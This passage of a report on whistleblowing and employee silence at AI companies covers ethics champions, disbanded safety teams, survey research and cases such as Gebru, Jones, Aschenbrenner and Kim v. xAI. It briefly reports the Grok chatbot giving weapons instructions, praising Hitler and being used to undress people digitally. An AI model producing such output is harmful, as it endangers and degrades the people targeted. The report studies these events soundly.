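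When ethics work isn't part of the normal process, the person who insists on it takes a risk. One interviewee in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* had started his company's AI ethics work. He left because he expected that he would have to become a whistleblower if a serious problem appeared near a launch, and he saw no protections for someone in that position. Many interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised backgrounds, and several mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees described stress, and some had left their organisations by October 2020, within about a year of being interviewed. The researchers don't say why they left, so ethics work may not have been the reason.

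### Reorganisations and closed teams

An ethics worker who relies on personal relationships can lose much of their influence in a reorganisation, even if nobody intends it. The intern at the engagement company had three bosses in three months. He couldn't find people who knew what the company had already tried, which made him more likely to repeat old projects. A champion would have a similar problem if the one manager who took their advice moved to another division.

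Ethics staff are also easy to lay off. One person told Hadley and colleagues that responsible AI teams were often among the first to be cut, because they looked unproductive on measures designed for people who write code. Three interviewees expected these roles to be vulnerable in an economic downturn.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, had about 30 members in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere and left about seven. During the reorganisation, an executive told the team that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft eliminated the team in early 2023 while laying off 10,000 people, Platformer reported. Microsoft replied that over several years it had increased the number of people responsible for putting its principles into practice, both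 in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI. It kept that office and its network of champions.

Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI. It said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its wider research. In February 2026 it disbanded its small Mission Alignment team, which had promoted the company's mission to staff and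 the public, and reassigned the members. The company described this as a routine reorganisation.

The companies' explanations have some merit, because specialists who sit with product teams, like champions, hear about problems earlier. But specialists who are moved there also lose their shared budget and a leader who can argue for them with other executives. Losing a central team could be especially bad for champions, who may then have nobody to send a difficult case to. Outsiders could judge a merger better if the company published how many people still did the work a year later and whether any of them could delay a launch.

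### Support from leaders, and what has changed

Interviewees in most of these studies wanted senior managers to give ethics work more time, money or authority. A former ethics worker in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* said that sometimes no vice-president would support the team if that meant delaying somebody's launch. Hadley and colleagues asked 17 people what makes internal governance of AI succeed. Six named leaders' support, and about three considered it the most important factor. Ten named integration with bodies and methods the organisation already had, such as a bank's checks on its financial models.

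Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) describes companies that have made the review of new products more formal. They require an early impact assessment and, for sensitive uses that might treat some groups unfairly, keep the ethics team involved until the end. Sanna Ali, who led the interviews for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, favours this approach because ethics workers no longer have to persuade each team that their work matters. She also warns that teams may tick the boxes for the easy steps and ignore the hard ones. The governance team that Nahar and colleagues observed had that problem even though far less was compulsory.

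Newer research partly contradicts the picture of isolated volunteers. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, studies published since 2023 more often describe dedicated jobs and established procedures for testing fairness. Some companies include the quality of documentation in employees' performance targets. Most of the evidence for this trend comes from comparing studies of different people, but one researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they also thought AI ethics had become more important.

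Recent studies still report a lack of resources. More than 120 of the 161 papers in the review, including some from 2024 and 2025, report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other development work. Responsible AI teams remain short of staff, which contributes to burnout, and start-ups find it harder than large companies to find resources for the work. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, though its conclusions are not favourable to the industry.

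In several of the studies, practitioners said that pointing to existing or expected regulation was a good way to win their leaders' support. If so, the EU may have weakened some champions' best argument when it postponed its rules on high-risk systems such as hiring models.

### Are champions decoration?

Critics of corporate AI ethics often call it "ethics washing", meaning that a company hires ethics staff or names champions to look responsible without intending to change its products. Some of the evidence fits this criticism. Companies launched products without consulting their ethics teams, and managers refused to delay launches when ethics workers asked them to. Four of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed said responsible AI could be a marketing exercise or a performance.

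But a programme can be ineffective without anyone intending it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* explains the gap using "decoupling", an idea from organisational research that describes formal policy and everyday practice drifting apart. A school principal may sincerely announce a new teaching policy but have little control over what teachers do in their classrooms. Similarly, an executive may believe in the company's AI principles but set launch dates that leave no time to apply them.

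Metcalf and colleagues argue that ethics work risks being absorbed into the industry's faith in technology, merit and markets. Ethics owners looked for gaps in the company's structure where they could add a process, which rarely let them question the business itself. Several interviewees in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* described a case where the right answer was not to use AI for the feature at all. A champion who can only suggest improvements will find that hard to say. For this reason, several of the 13 discussion groups at a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues wanted people at many levels to be able to veto a system.

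Defenders of champions can reply that informal influence leaves little evidence. If a champion persuades a team at a planning meeting not to use graduation dates, there may be no record that anyone considered them. If the champion presents the change as a quality improvement, any record that exists won't mention ethics. The interviews give this reply some support. Ethics workers did get changes made, though inconsistently, and *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* rejects "ethics washing" as too simple an explanation.

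But a champion with no influence also leaves no traces. An organisation could settle much of the argument by keeping a short log of what each champion recommended, when, and what the team did about it. In the invented hiring model example, the log would record that the manager rejected the champion's advice. One such entry wouldn't prove much, since the manager might have been unusually stubborn. If most entries about sensitive systems recorded rejected advice, the organisation should either give its champions more authority or stop presenting them as a safeguard.

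### Evidence from software security and hospitals

The evidence on security champions, the obvious comparison, is not much better. In *Establishing a Security Champion in Agile Software Teams*, Aalvik, Cruzes and colleagues (2023) reviewed 11 studies and drew from them 14 steps and 32 actions for establishing a programme. They give practical advice on running one but did not measure whether it reduces security flaws.

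BSIMM15, an industry survey of software security practices, found that 92% of the firms in its top-scoring fifth had security champions, according to Information Security Buzz. Having a champions programme is one of the practices that earn a firm points, so the figure partly reflects how the survey scores firms. Firms that spend heavily on security may also be more likely to have both champions and safer software, even if the champions contribute little.

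The strongest evidence on champions comes from health care, where hospitals and clinics use them to promote new practices and equipment, such as hip protectors for patients who might fall. *The effectiveness of champions in implementing innovations in health care* (Santos, Graham and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 35 quantitative studies. Five of the seven that looked at whole organisations linked champions with greater use of the new practice. Results for individual staff and patients were mixed or scarce, and the review could not establish that champions caused the improvements. Most of the studies recorded only whether a champion was present, so they can't show which activities helped. An earlier analysis of three randomised trials in care homes, cited in the review, found low-certainty evidence that champions may help staff follow guidelines.

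Hospital champions usually promote something their organisation has already decided it wants. AI ethics champions sometimes do this too, for example when they get teams to register their systems and complete impact assessments. The hospital results are mildly encouraging for that part of the role, but much less relevant when a champion asks a manager to postpone a launch.

A large company could run a better test by introducing champions to a random half of its AI teams first. Independent reviewers would need to examine every team's systems before launch, because teams with champions will probably report more problems simply by looking for them. If 40% of systems would normally launch with a serious unresolved problem and champions cut this to 20%, the company would need about 80 teams in each group, with one system per team, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few firms have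 160 teams building AI, but the largest technology companies might. Microsoft could instead give a random half of its existing champions a protected day a week for the role and see whether their teams fixed more problems before launch.

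## When employees speak up and when they stay silent

Hotlines, champions and legal protection all depend on an employee deciding to speak up. Before doing so, the employee has to notice a problem, judge it serious, feel responsible for raising it, expect that raising it will help, and accept the risks of doing so. People rarely go through these steps so neatly, but they can stop at any of them.

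### Where a concern can stop

The evaluator noticed the unfinished test only by looking at the logs. A colleague who read only the results summary would have had nothing to report. People also seem to recognise misconduct more easily when told what to look for. ECI's *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) covered 26 specific kinds of misconduct, and in the median country 65% of employees had seen at least one in the past year. In Ethisphere's *2024 Ethical Culture Report* (2024), only 5% of respondents said they had seen unethical behaviour or business misconduct. The samples also differed, but the wording probably explains much of the gap.

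The evaluator must then decide whether the log matters, and other people's calm can be misleading. In a 1968 study, *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two people whom the researchers had told to ignore it. If five colleagues have opened the same log and said nothing, the evaluator and each of the five may take the others' silence to mean there is an innocent explanation.

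Employees may also think reporting is somebody else's job. An ethics champion could make this worse, because everyone on the team knows that someone already handles ethical concerns.

Employees then consider whether a report would change anything. Someone whose manager never answered their last two warnings will probably think it wouldn't. Even employees who aren't dismissed for reporting may face an awkward meeting or get a reputation for being difficult.

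Losses at each step add up quickly. If 80% of concerns survive each of the five steps, only 33% end in a report. If 80% survive each of the first four steps but only 30% survive the fifth, fear of the consequences, 12% end in a report. Removing that fear entirely would raise this to 41%, but the other 59% would still be lost at the earlier steps, where a law against retaliation has little effect.

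### What people keep to themselves

Employees often stay silent about everyday matters rather than crimes. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in industries such as consulting, finance and advertising. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important, according to a summary by Psych Safety, a website that reviews research on the subject. The issue they most often withheld was a colleague's or supervisor's competence or performance. The most common reason was fear that others would see them negatively, which could damage relationships they valued. The third most common was the belief that speaking up would make no difference. The interviewees were all part-time MBA students, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But if employees mainly fear becoming known as troublemakers, legal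 protection can only partly help, because it can't control what colleagues think of them.

The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson calls a team psychologically safe if its members share a belief that they can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) describes her study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Members of safer teams were more likely to discuss errors and do other things that help a team learn, and these teams also tended to perform better. Success may make people feel safe, so the causation could partly run the other way. Edmondson's earlier work in hospitals suggests that more reports don't necessarily mean more mistakes. Nursing teams with better leadership recorded more medication errors, apparently because their members were more willing to mention them.

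Some silence comes from habits that people bring from earlier jobs. Detert and Edmondson, in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), identified five unspoken rules:

- Criticising a process the boss helped to create amounts to criticising the boss.
- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms careers.

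People who believed these rules more strongly stayed silent more often, even after the researchers controlled for other known causes of silence. A new manager who sincerely wants to hear bad news may therefore hear little of it at first. The rule about solid data is especially awkward for the evaluator, whose log breaks off without explanation. The obvious way to find out why is to ask whoever stopped the test.

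People can also raise a concern so gently that nobody notices it. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (2026) describes a consulting firm where staff completed a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI interviewer. In 20–41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, someone rated a theme favourably and later voiced a substantive concern about it. Employees often softened their concerns or avoided blaming anyone. The evaluator might similarly write that the team "may want to revisit test coverage", and a busy manager could fail to realise that this was a warning.

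### How many people report

The latest large survey to measure both reporting and retaliation appears in the Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024). The table compares it with the ECI and Ethisphere surveys.

| Survey | Respondents | Saw misconduct in the past year | Witnesses who reported it | Reporters who faced retaliation |
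|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Business Ethics, 2024 | 12,000 in 16 countries | 25% | 64% | 46% |
| ECI, 2022–23 | 75,495 in 42 countries | 65% | 72% | 46% |
| Ethisphere, 2020–24 | About 2 million | 5% | 50% | – |

The retaliation figures are self-reported and include disadvantages much milder than dismissal. The earlier expected-value example gave the evaluator a 40% chance of dismissal, which looks too high for an ordinary report, but few ordinary reports threaten the release of a frontier model. The Institute of Business Ethics found that employees under 35 were more likely than those aged 55 and over to report misconduct (70% against 54%) and to suffer for it (52% against 33%). Retaliation also tends to begin soon after the report. In earlier ECI research, the first acts came within three weeks, so a company should check on the person well before the investigation ends.

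Ethisphere found that 93% of employees said they would report misconduct if they saw it, but only 50% of those who had seen it did so. This comparison may exaggerate the gap, because people who see misconduct may work in worse places than everyone else. But Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people, and found that features of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were more closely related to intending to report than to actually reporting. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, complains that researchers have repeated the worry about intentions for decades without doing much to test it. Until they do, studies that ask about imaginary cases are weak evidence of how people behave.

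### Fear and futility

Employees who stay silent usually say they expect to suffer for reporting a concern or expect nothing to change. These reasons need different remedies, because a promise not to retaliate does nothing for someone who expects to be ignored, and prompt action on other people's concerns may not reassure someone who expects to be fired.

In surveys, employees cite fear and futility equally often as reasons for staying silent. The Institute of Business Ethics found that 34% of employees cited fear for their job and 34% doubted that their organisation would take corrective action. Ethisphere found that 48% of people who had kept quiet about misconduct cited each reason. But among people explaining why they would be unwilling to report in future, more cited fear (43%) than futility (34%). People may therefore underestimate how much futility would deter them, although the two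 groups of respondents were different.

*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) treats voice and silence as separate behaviours. On any one issue a person either speaks or doesn't, but over a year someone could raise 20 small problems and hide one large one. The paper combined the results of earlier studies with a six-month study of employees, and found a correlation of only −0.15 between voice and silence. Expecting to have an impact was more strongly related to voice, and psychological safety was more strongly related to silence.

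According to Psych Safety, in combined results from 162 papers, expected impact accounted for 67% of the explained variation in speaking up, and safety for 28%. For silence, safety accounted for 85% and expected impact for 11%. These are shares of the variation the two factors explained together, not of all the variation between people.

So futility probably matters more for the ordinary doubts a team should discuss every week, and fear matters more for concerns people deliberately hold back. Concerns that could prevent a disaster if raised are more likely to be in the second group, which is a reason to deal with fear first inside a frontier developer. Futility may be the bigger obstacle to reporting to government, given how little confidence frontier lab employees had in officials in the survey mentioned earlier.

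NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of health care workers, in which feeling powerless was an important cause of silence. A junior employee who feels powerless may expect the boss both to ignore a warning and to hold it against them.

### Evidence from software and AI staff

*It's about power* (2023), by Widder, Zhen and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of software engineers' concerns, drawing on a survey of 115 people and interviews with 21 across five continents. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether the engineers' industry should exist at all, and included military uses, surveillance, privacy and advertising. Many engineers recognised problems easily, but their employers' incentives and their own insecurity, including over money and immigration status, held them back. Even relatively powerful engineers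 often couldn't resolve their concerns. The researchers conclude that companies and others should do less to help engineers spot ethical problems and more to help them gain the power, including collective power, to fix them.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity or vesting.

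The 82% figure is less informative than it looks because the question would cover both someone who hid evidence of a dangerous model and someone who didn't correct an optimistic accuracy figure on a slide. It is also close to the 85% of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees, none of whom was building frontier AI, who had felt unable to raise something important. AI companies may be normal in this respect, though the fear of losing equity seems more distinctive.

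People who only use AI at work have similar worries. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. The survey found that 28% of employees had seen AI tools produce dangerously wrong, unethical or biased output. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour internally, because they feared retaliation. This survey is probably the more relevant one for ordinary organisations like the analyst's firm.

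AIWI and Coventry University have designed a survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels people use. AIWI doesn't plan to rank the companies. It was still collecting answers in June 2026 and does not appear to have published results. Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI plans to filter out impostors partly by asking trivial questions that only insiders could answer. Even the genuine respondents will mostly be people willing to answer a whistleblower group's questions.

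### What is particular to AI work

Unlike an accountant who finds a forged invoice, AI staff often have to warn about something that probably won't happen. Suppose an evaluator raises five separate risks, each with a 2% chance of causing serious harm. Every warning could be justified, yet there is a 90% chance that none of the five harms occurs. Colleagues may then remember the evaluator as having been wrong five times, and the evaluator may hesitate before raising a sixth risk.

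An accountant knows that forgery is misconduct, but AI companies have no comparable agreement on how much testing is enough or what level of risk should stop a release. In Ethisphere's survey of more ordinary misconduct, 19% of those who stayed silent weren't sure the misconduct was significant enough to report. The share could easily be higher for AI risks.

Employees who hold company shares can lose money by reporting a problem, even anonymously. Suppose the invented evaluator has $1 million in unvested shares. If an anonymous safety report became public and reduced the company's value by 5%, the evaluator would lose $50,000. A thousand colleagues with the same holding would lose $50 million between them, and they might resent the evaluator even if they agreed about the test.

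Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and their staff move between them, so one hostile reference could close off much of a specialist's job market. Employees also learn from colleagues' dismissals, even when they cannot tell whether those dismissals were justified. In October 2026, for example, three former OpenAI employees said the company had fired them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Discussing another disputed dismissal at OpenAI, Sayidali and colleagues argue that the near impossibility of proving retaliation is itself a message to everyone still at the company.

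For some employees, losing the job could mean leaving the country. Someone in the United States on an H-1B visa, which many technology companies use to hire foreign specialists, generally has up to 60 days after the job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Even a strong retaliation claim won't be decided in that time.

Loyalty to a mission can lead employees to speak up or to stay silent. Many people join a frontier developer because they think powerful AI is coming anyway and want a careful company to build it first. They may tell themselves that a damaging report would help a more reckless competitor. But people who joined to make AI safe may be less willing than most to watch the company break a safety promise, and more willing to give up money over it. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger.

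### Experiments on rewards and motives

One way to encourage reporting is to pay people for it. Feldman and Lobel tested this in *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), using survey experiments with more than 2,000 employees. They described wrongdoing at work and compared four legal incentives to report it: rewards, protection from retaliation, a duty to report and penalties for staying silent. When people already felt strongly that the conduct was wrong, offering money could be unnecessary or even make them less willing to report, perhaps because it made an ethical act look like a purchase. Money was more useful when the wrongdoing provoked little moral outrage. Participants also thought that other people cared more about money than they did themselves.

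These cases were hypothetical, and people may not do what they say they would. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) used real payments in a laboratory game where participants played managers, employees and members of the public. A manager could benefit the firm at the public's expense by breaking a rule, and employees could report it. Rewards made reporting significantly more likely and did not substantially weaken people's other motives for reporting.

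In some versions of the game, the public could express approval or disapproval of the whistleblower. This encouraged reporting when the public understood the harm the rule-breaking caused, and discouraged it when they didn't. This seems relevant to AI. Most people would see at once why it is unfair to reject a qualified applicant for being 58, so the analyst could expect some sympathy. The evaluator would have to explain what a dangerous-capability test is and why an unfinished one matters when nobody has been hurt, so confidentiality is probably more valuable to them.

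Neither experiment put participants' careers, visas or friendships at work at risk. Together they suggest that a reward can help, particularly for technical violations that don't feel shocking, but that a small reward for exposing something terrible might be worse than no reward.

### Advice before a report

A well-informed outsider could help with several of these obstacles. Confidential advice services let an employee ask whether a concern is serious, what the law protects and whom to tell, before making any accusation. AIWI recommends getting legal and expert guidance before raising anything, even internally, and directs people to lawyers who work for free. This makes sense for the evaluator, whose protection depends on whom they tell and how they describe the problem, but it would be excessive for an ordinary question to a colleague.

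Legal advice doesn't settle whether the concern is technically sound. AIWI also runs a service, Third Opinion, that puts questions to independent experts without requiring insiders to give their names or reveal confidential information. The evaluator could ask whether a developer can reasonably conclude anything from a cyberattack test that stopped after 40% of its tasks. An expert could answer without seeing the log or knowing which company was involved. If the expert explained that the remaining tasks were only harder versions of ones the model had already failed, the evaluator might drop the matter.

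Psst.org, another nonprofit, helps employees who worry that they are alone in their concerns. People leave information in an encrypted digital safe, and its lawyers look for others with matching concerns. If three of the five colleagues who had opened the log did this, they could find out that they were not the only ones and decide together what to do. Concerns raised by a group are also harder to dismiss as the complaints of one difficult employee.

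In Britain, the charity Protect runs a free advice line for workers in any industry, and the EU Whistleblower Directive requires member states to ensure access to free, independent advice. These services will suit the analyst better than the evaluator, because their advisers know employment law well but may never have seen a model evaluation.

Seeking advice carries some risk. Confidentiality agreements may prohibit employees from sharing documents with outside experts, although American trade-secrets law makes an exception for some confidential disclosures to lawyers. Advisers may also have their own views, and a group that campaigns on AI risk could be too quick to see danger, which is a reason to consult a technical expert who doesn't work for it. There seems to be no study of whether advice services lead to more or better reports.

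Companies can also have outsiders ask employees about problems. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that outside reviewers check whether developers follow their own frameworks, partly by interviewing staff. They cite evidence that employees may tell such a reviewer about problems they hadn't shared with senior management, but warn that some will censor themselves. An evaluator who would never volunteer that some tests hadn't finished might still answer truthfully if a reviewer asked.

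### Which conditions help most

The evidence supports some conditions for speaking up much better than others. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. **People expect their concerns to have an effect.** Sherf and colleagues' combined studies and six-month follow-up both support this. A company could act on it by telling staff what it did about the last ten safety concerns, including those it rejected and why.
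2. **Speaking up carries little personal risk.** The same research supports this, mainly for concerns that people are holding back. It ranks slightly lower here because feeling safe does less to make people speak up in general.
3. **Managers regularly invite concerns.** SIOP, a professional body for organisational psychologists, considers leadership possibly one of the best-supported influences on voice. In Ethisphere's *2025 Ethics & Compliance Report* (2025), people who often discussed ethics with their managers were 30 percentage points more likely to report misconduct they saw, and 43 points more likely to believe the organisation would act. Good managers may do many other things right, so the conversations themselves probably explain only part of this.
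4. **Staff know what to report and where.** In Ethisphere's 2024 survey, 14% of silent witnesses weren't sure whom to contact. A frontier developer could list examples, such as a safety test that stopped early, but nobody has tested how much such a list would help.
5. **Rewards and publicity suit the kind of wrongdoing.** The experiments are careful, but they involve imaginary cases or small stakes.
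6. **Independent advice is available before a report.** The case for this rests on reasoning about the earlier obstacles. It is cheap enough to be worth trying anyway, and a service could learn a lot by asking its users six months later what they did.

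## What followed when AI employees raised concerns

The public knows of a few AI employees who raised concerns, mostly because they lost their jobs or took those concerns outside the company. The table compares five of them. Four left in disputed circumstances, and no court is known to have ruled on any of the cases.

| Person | Concern | Told first | Cost to the person | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
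| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | Risks of large language models | Her manager, who approved her paper | Lost her job | Google reorganised its work on responsible AI |
| Shane Jones, Microsoft, 2024 | An image generator that made violent and sexualised pictures | Microsoft | Apparently kept his job | Microsoft updated some safety features |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Weak protection against theft of AI secrets | Colleagues and senior managers | Dismissed | Nothing clearly due to him |
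| A safety executive, OpenAI, 2026 | A product launch and child safety | People inside the company | Dismissed | Unclear |
| Devin Kim, xAI, 2025 | Racial bias, and help with making weapons | His supervisor and a safety adviser | Dismissed; says he lost equity | Unclear |

### Google and Microsoft

Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology now behind chatbots. AIWI reports that her manager had approved the paper before executives blocked its publication. Google told her to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. She replied that she would arrange to leave unless the company met certain conditions, such as telling her who had reviewed the paper. Google answered that it accepted her resignation immediately, but Gebru says the company fired her.

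Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the team had submitted the paper too late for a proper review and had ignored relevant research. He could be right about the paper, but that wouldn't explain why Google ended her employment so quickly.

An open letter supporting Gebru gathered 7,000 signatures, and members of Congress sent Google questions. AIWI says the case contributed to the creation of Google's responsible AI unit. It is hard to tell whether this was an improvement, because Google fired Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, in the same month it reorganised the work. Google said Mitchell had broken its rules on confidential files. The paper still came out in March 2021.

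Jones managed software engineers at Microsoft but did not work on Copilot Designer, its image generator. When he reported the pictures it could produce, Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, which made the underlying model. He then published an open letter, and says Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down. He also wrote to members of Congress and, in March 2024, to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

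Microsoft pointed to its internal channels for such concerns. OpenAI said the technique Jones had reported did not bypass its safety systems. Jones had asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it was safer, but AIWI notes that the company never took it off the market.

AIWI reviewed six named cases, including Gebru's and Jones's. One person, apparently Jones, still works for the company concerned. It may have helped him that outsiders could check his claims, since a journalist could type the same prompts and look at the pictures. By contrast, nobody outside the evaluator's company can open the log of the unfinished test.

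### Two dismissals at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. In a podcast interview in June 2024, he said he had written a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most valuable secrets. He shared it with colleagues and senior managers and, after a security incident, with some board members. By his account, the company formally warned him for going to the board.

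OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said the official reason was that he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers. He also said that he had removed the sensitive parts, and that colleagues often asked outsiders for comments in this way. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal, and disputed other statements he had made about the company.

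Both sides could be partly right. Aschenbrenner had annoyed senior people with his memo and had also, by his own account, sent a document outside the company. As in the Lawson case, a court could accept that a company had more than one motive. He does not appear to have sued, so nobody has questioned the managers involved under oath.

The safety executive's case is even harder to judge. Sayidali and colleagues say that OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The Wall Street Journal, whose report they rely on, identified the product as an "adult mode". OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she flatly denies.

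The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks, because objecting to launches is part of a safety executive's job. If she raised a serious objection every month, a dismissal on any date would come within weeks of one, whatever the reason for it. Knowing when the discrimination complaint arrived, who investigated it and how the company had treated similar complaints would be much more informative. OpenAI has good reason to keep some of this private to protect the employee who complained, but that privacy would also hide retaliation.

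### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

*Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, 2026) is the fullest account of any of these cases. Kim's lawyers filed it on 9 June 2026 in Santa Clara County, California. It gives only Kim's side, and everything in the next three paragraphs is his allegation.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and was promoted that December. From then on he complained that the company gave AI safety too little staff and attention. He raised this mainly with Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who had become his supervisor, and Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser. In 2025 he warned that xAI's chatbot, Grok, could give people usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons. He proposed strengthening the tests and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. Ba responded to such warnings by saying that "AI safety is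 useless".

In June 2025 Kim and Hendrycks began studying whether Grok treated racial groups differently. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler". The company blamed bad code, but Kim blames clumsy instructions meant to correct a political bias. Kim then moved to the safety team full-time, and in August he sent the legal department a written report on discrimination in the model. He also presented his findings to the head of legal and later to Elon Musk, who ran the company.

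On Friday 12 September Kim gave Musk a progress report. On Monday evening Ba told Kim that the safety project was "not working out" and fired him, shortly before Kim and Hendrycks were due to demonstrate their work. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected. That night, Hendrycks told Kim that Ba had kept changing his reason for the dismissal. Kim asked Musk for his job back and got no answer.

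If this account is accurate, Kim raised his concerns inside the company about as thoroughly as anyone could, telling his supervisor, the safety adviser, the lawyers and the head of the company. He doesn't claim to have gone to a regulator or a journalist while he worked there. California's general whistleblower law applies even when reporting is part of the person's job, so having joined the safety team shouldn't count against him.

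His difficulty is that xAI dismissed him more than three months before SB 53 took effect. He therefore needs to have reasonably believed that the company was breaking a law, and his lawyers offer several:

- A federal law forbids giving weapons instructions to a person known to intend violence. It may be hard to apply to a chatbot whose maker knows little about most of its users.
- A section of California's Government Code states that nobody should face discrimination in the design or use of AI. It reads more like a statement of policy than a rule a private company can break.
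- Consumer protection laws forbid misleading claims about a product. This looks like the most promising of the three, if xAI told customers that Grok was fair while its own staff were finding racial bias.

Kim also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests that EU law required, until Musk intervened. That would be a clearer violation than most of what Kim reported, but his lawyers don't list it among the things he complained about.

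xAI could answer that Musk had welcomed Kim's work, so the company had no reason to punish him for it. Kim's lawyers anticipate this by arguing that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba defied him. Much may therefore depend on what Ba knew and said in those few days. Hendrycks could be an important witness, but xAI's lawyers would probably question his independence. He co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had named Kim as its president about a week before the suit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

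Kim seeks lost pay and benefits, damages for emotional distress, and punitive damages. He says xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity from vesting. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, is also a defendant. Kim sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing. Neither company immediately commented. By early December 2026 there were no public reports of a ruling, a settlement or a formal answer from either company, so Kim's allegations remain untested.

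Later events support Kim's concerns less than his lawyers suggest. His suit came months after a global uproar over people using Grok to digitally undress others, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). His lawyers call his concerns "remarkably prescient" because of that uproar, but his most specific warnings were about weapons and racial bias. He came closest to anticipating the uproar in December 2024, when he complained, after xAI released an image generator, that safety had too few resources.

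### Resigning in public

Some employees resigned and explained their reasons publicly, rather than reporting a particular violation. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes how safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic did this within about a week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a letter warning that the world was in peril from AI and several other crises. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in the New York Times that she had resigned over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

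In September another researcher left Anthropic and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague publicly agreed, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026).

None of these people needed to identify a broken law. Whistleblower statutes do little for someone who thinks that the whole industry is moving too fast, or that advertising will corrupt a product people confide in. Resigning lets them say so publicly, and it makes their concern believable because they give up a salary and usually unvested shares. They also no longer have to help build something they object to.

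Unlike a resignation, a report can compel someone to investigate. If an evaluator resigned over an unfinished test, nobody would have to rerun it, and the evaluator, without access to the logs, couldn't check whether the company had fixed the problem. Confidentiality agreements would still apply, so any public explanation might have to be vague and therefore easier to dismiss. Someone who resigns also generally can't claim wrongful dismissal unless the employer had made the job intolerable.

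The company's safety work can suffer too. Kim alleges that most of xAI's safety team left after his dismissal. If the most worried people leave first, the remaining staff may be less likely to object to the next release.

An employee can report first and resign if nothing happens. This keeps most of the benefits of both, although a report to the government may need to stay confidential for a while.

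### Petitions and anonymous leaks

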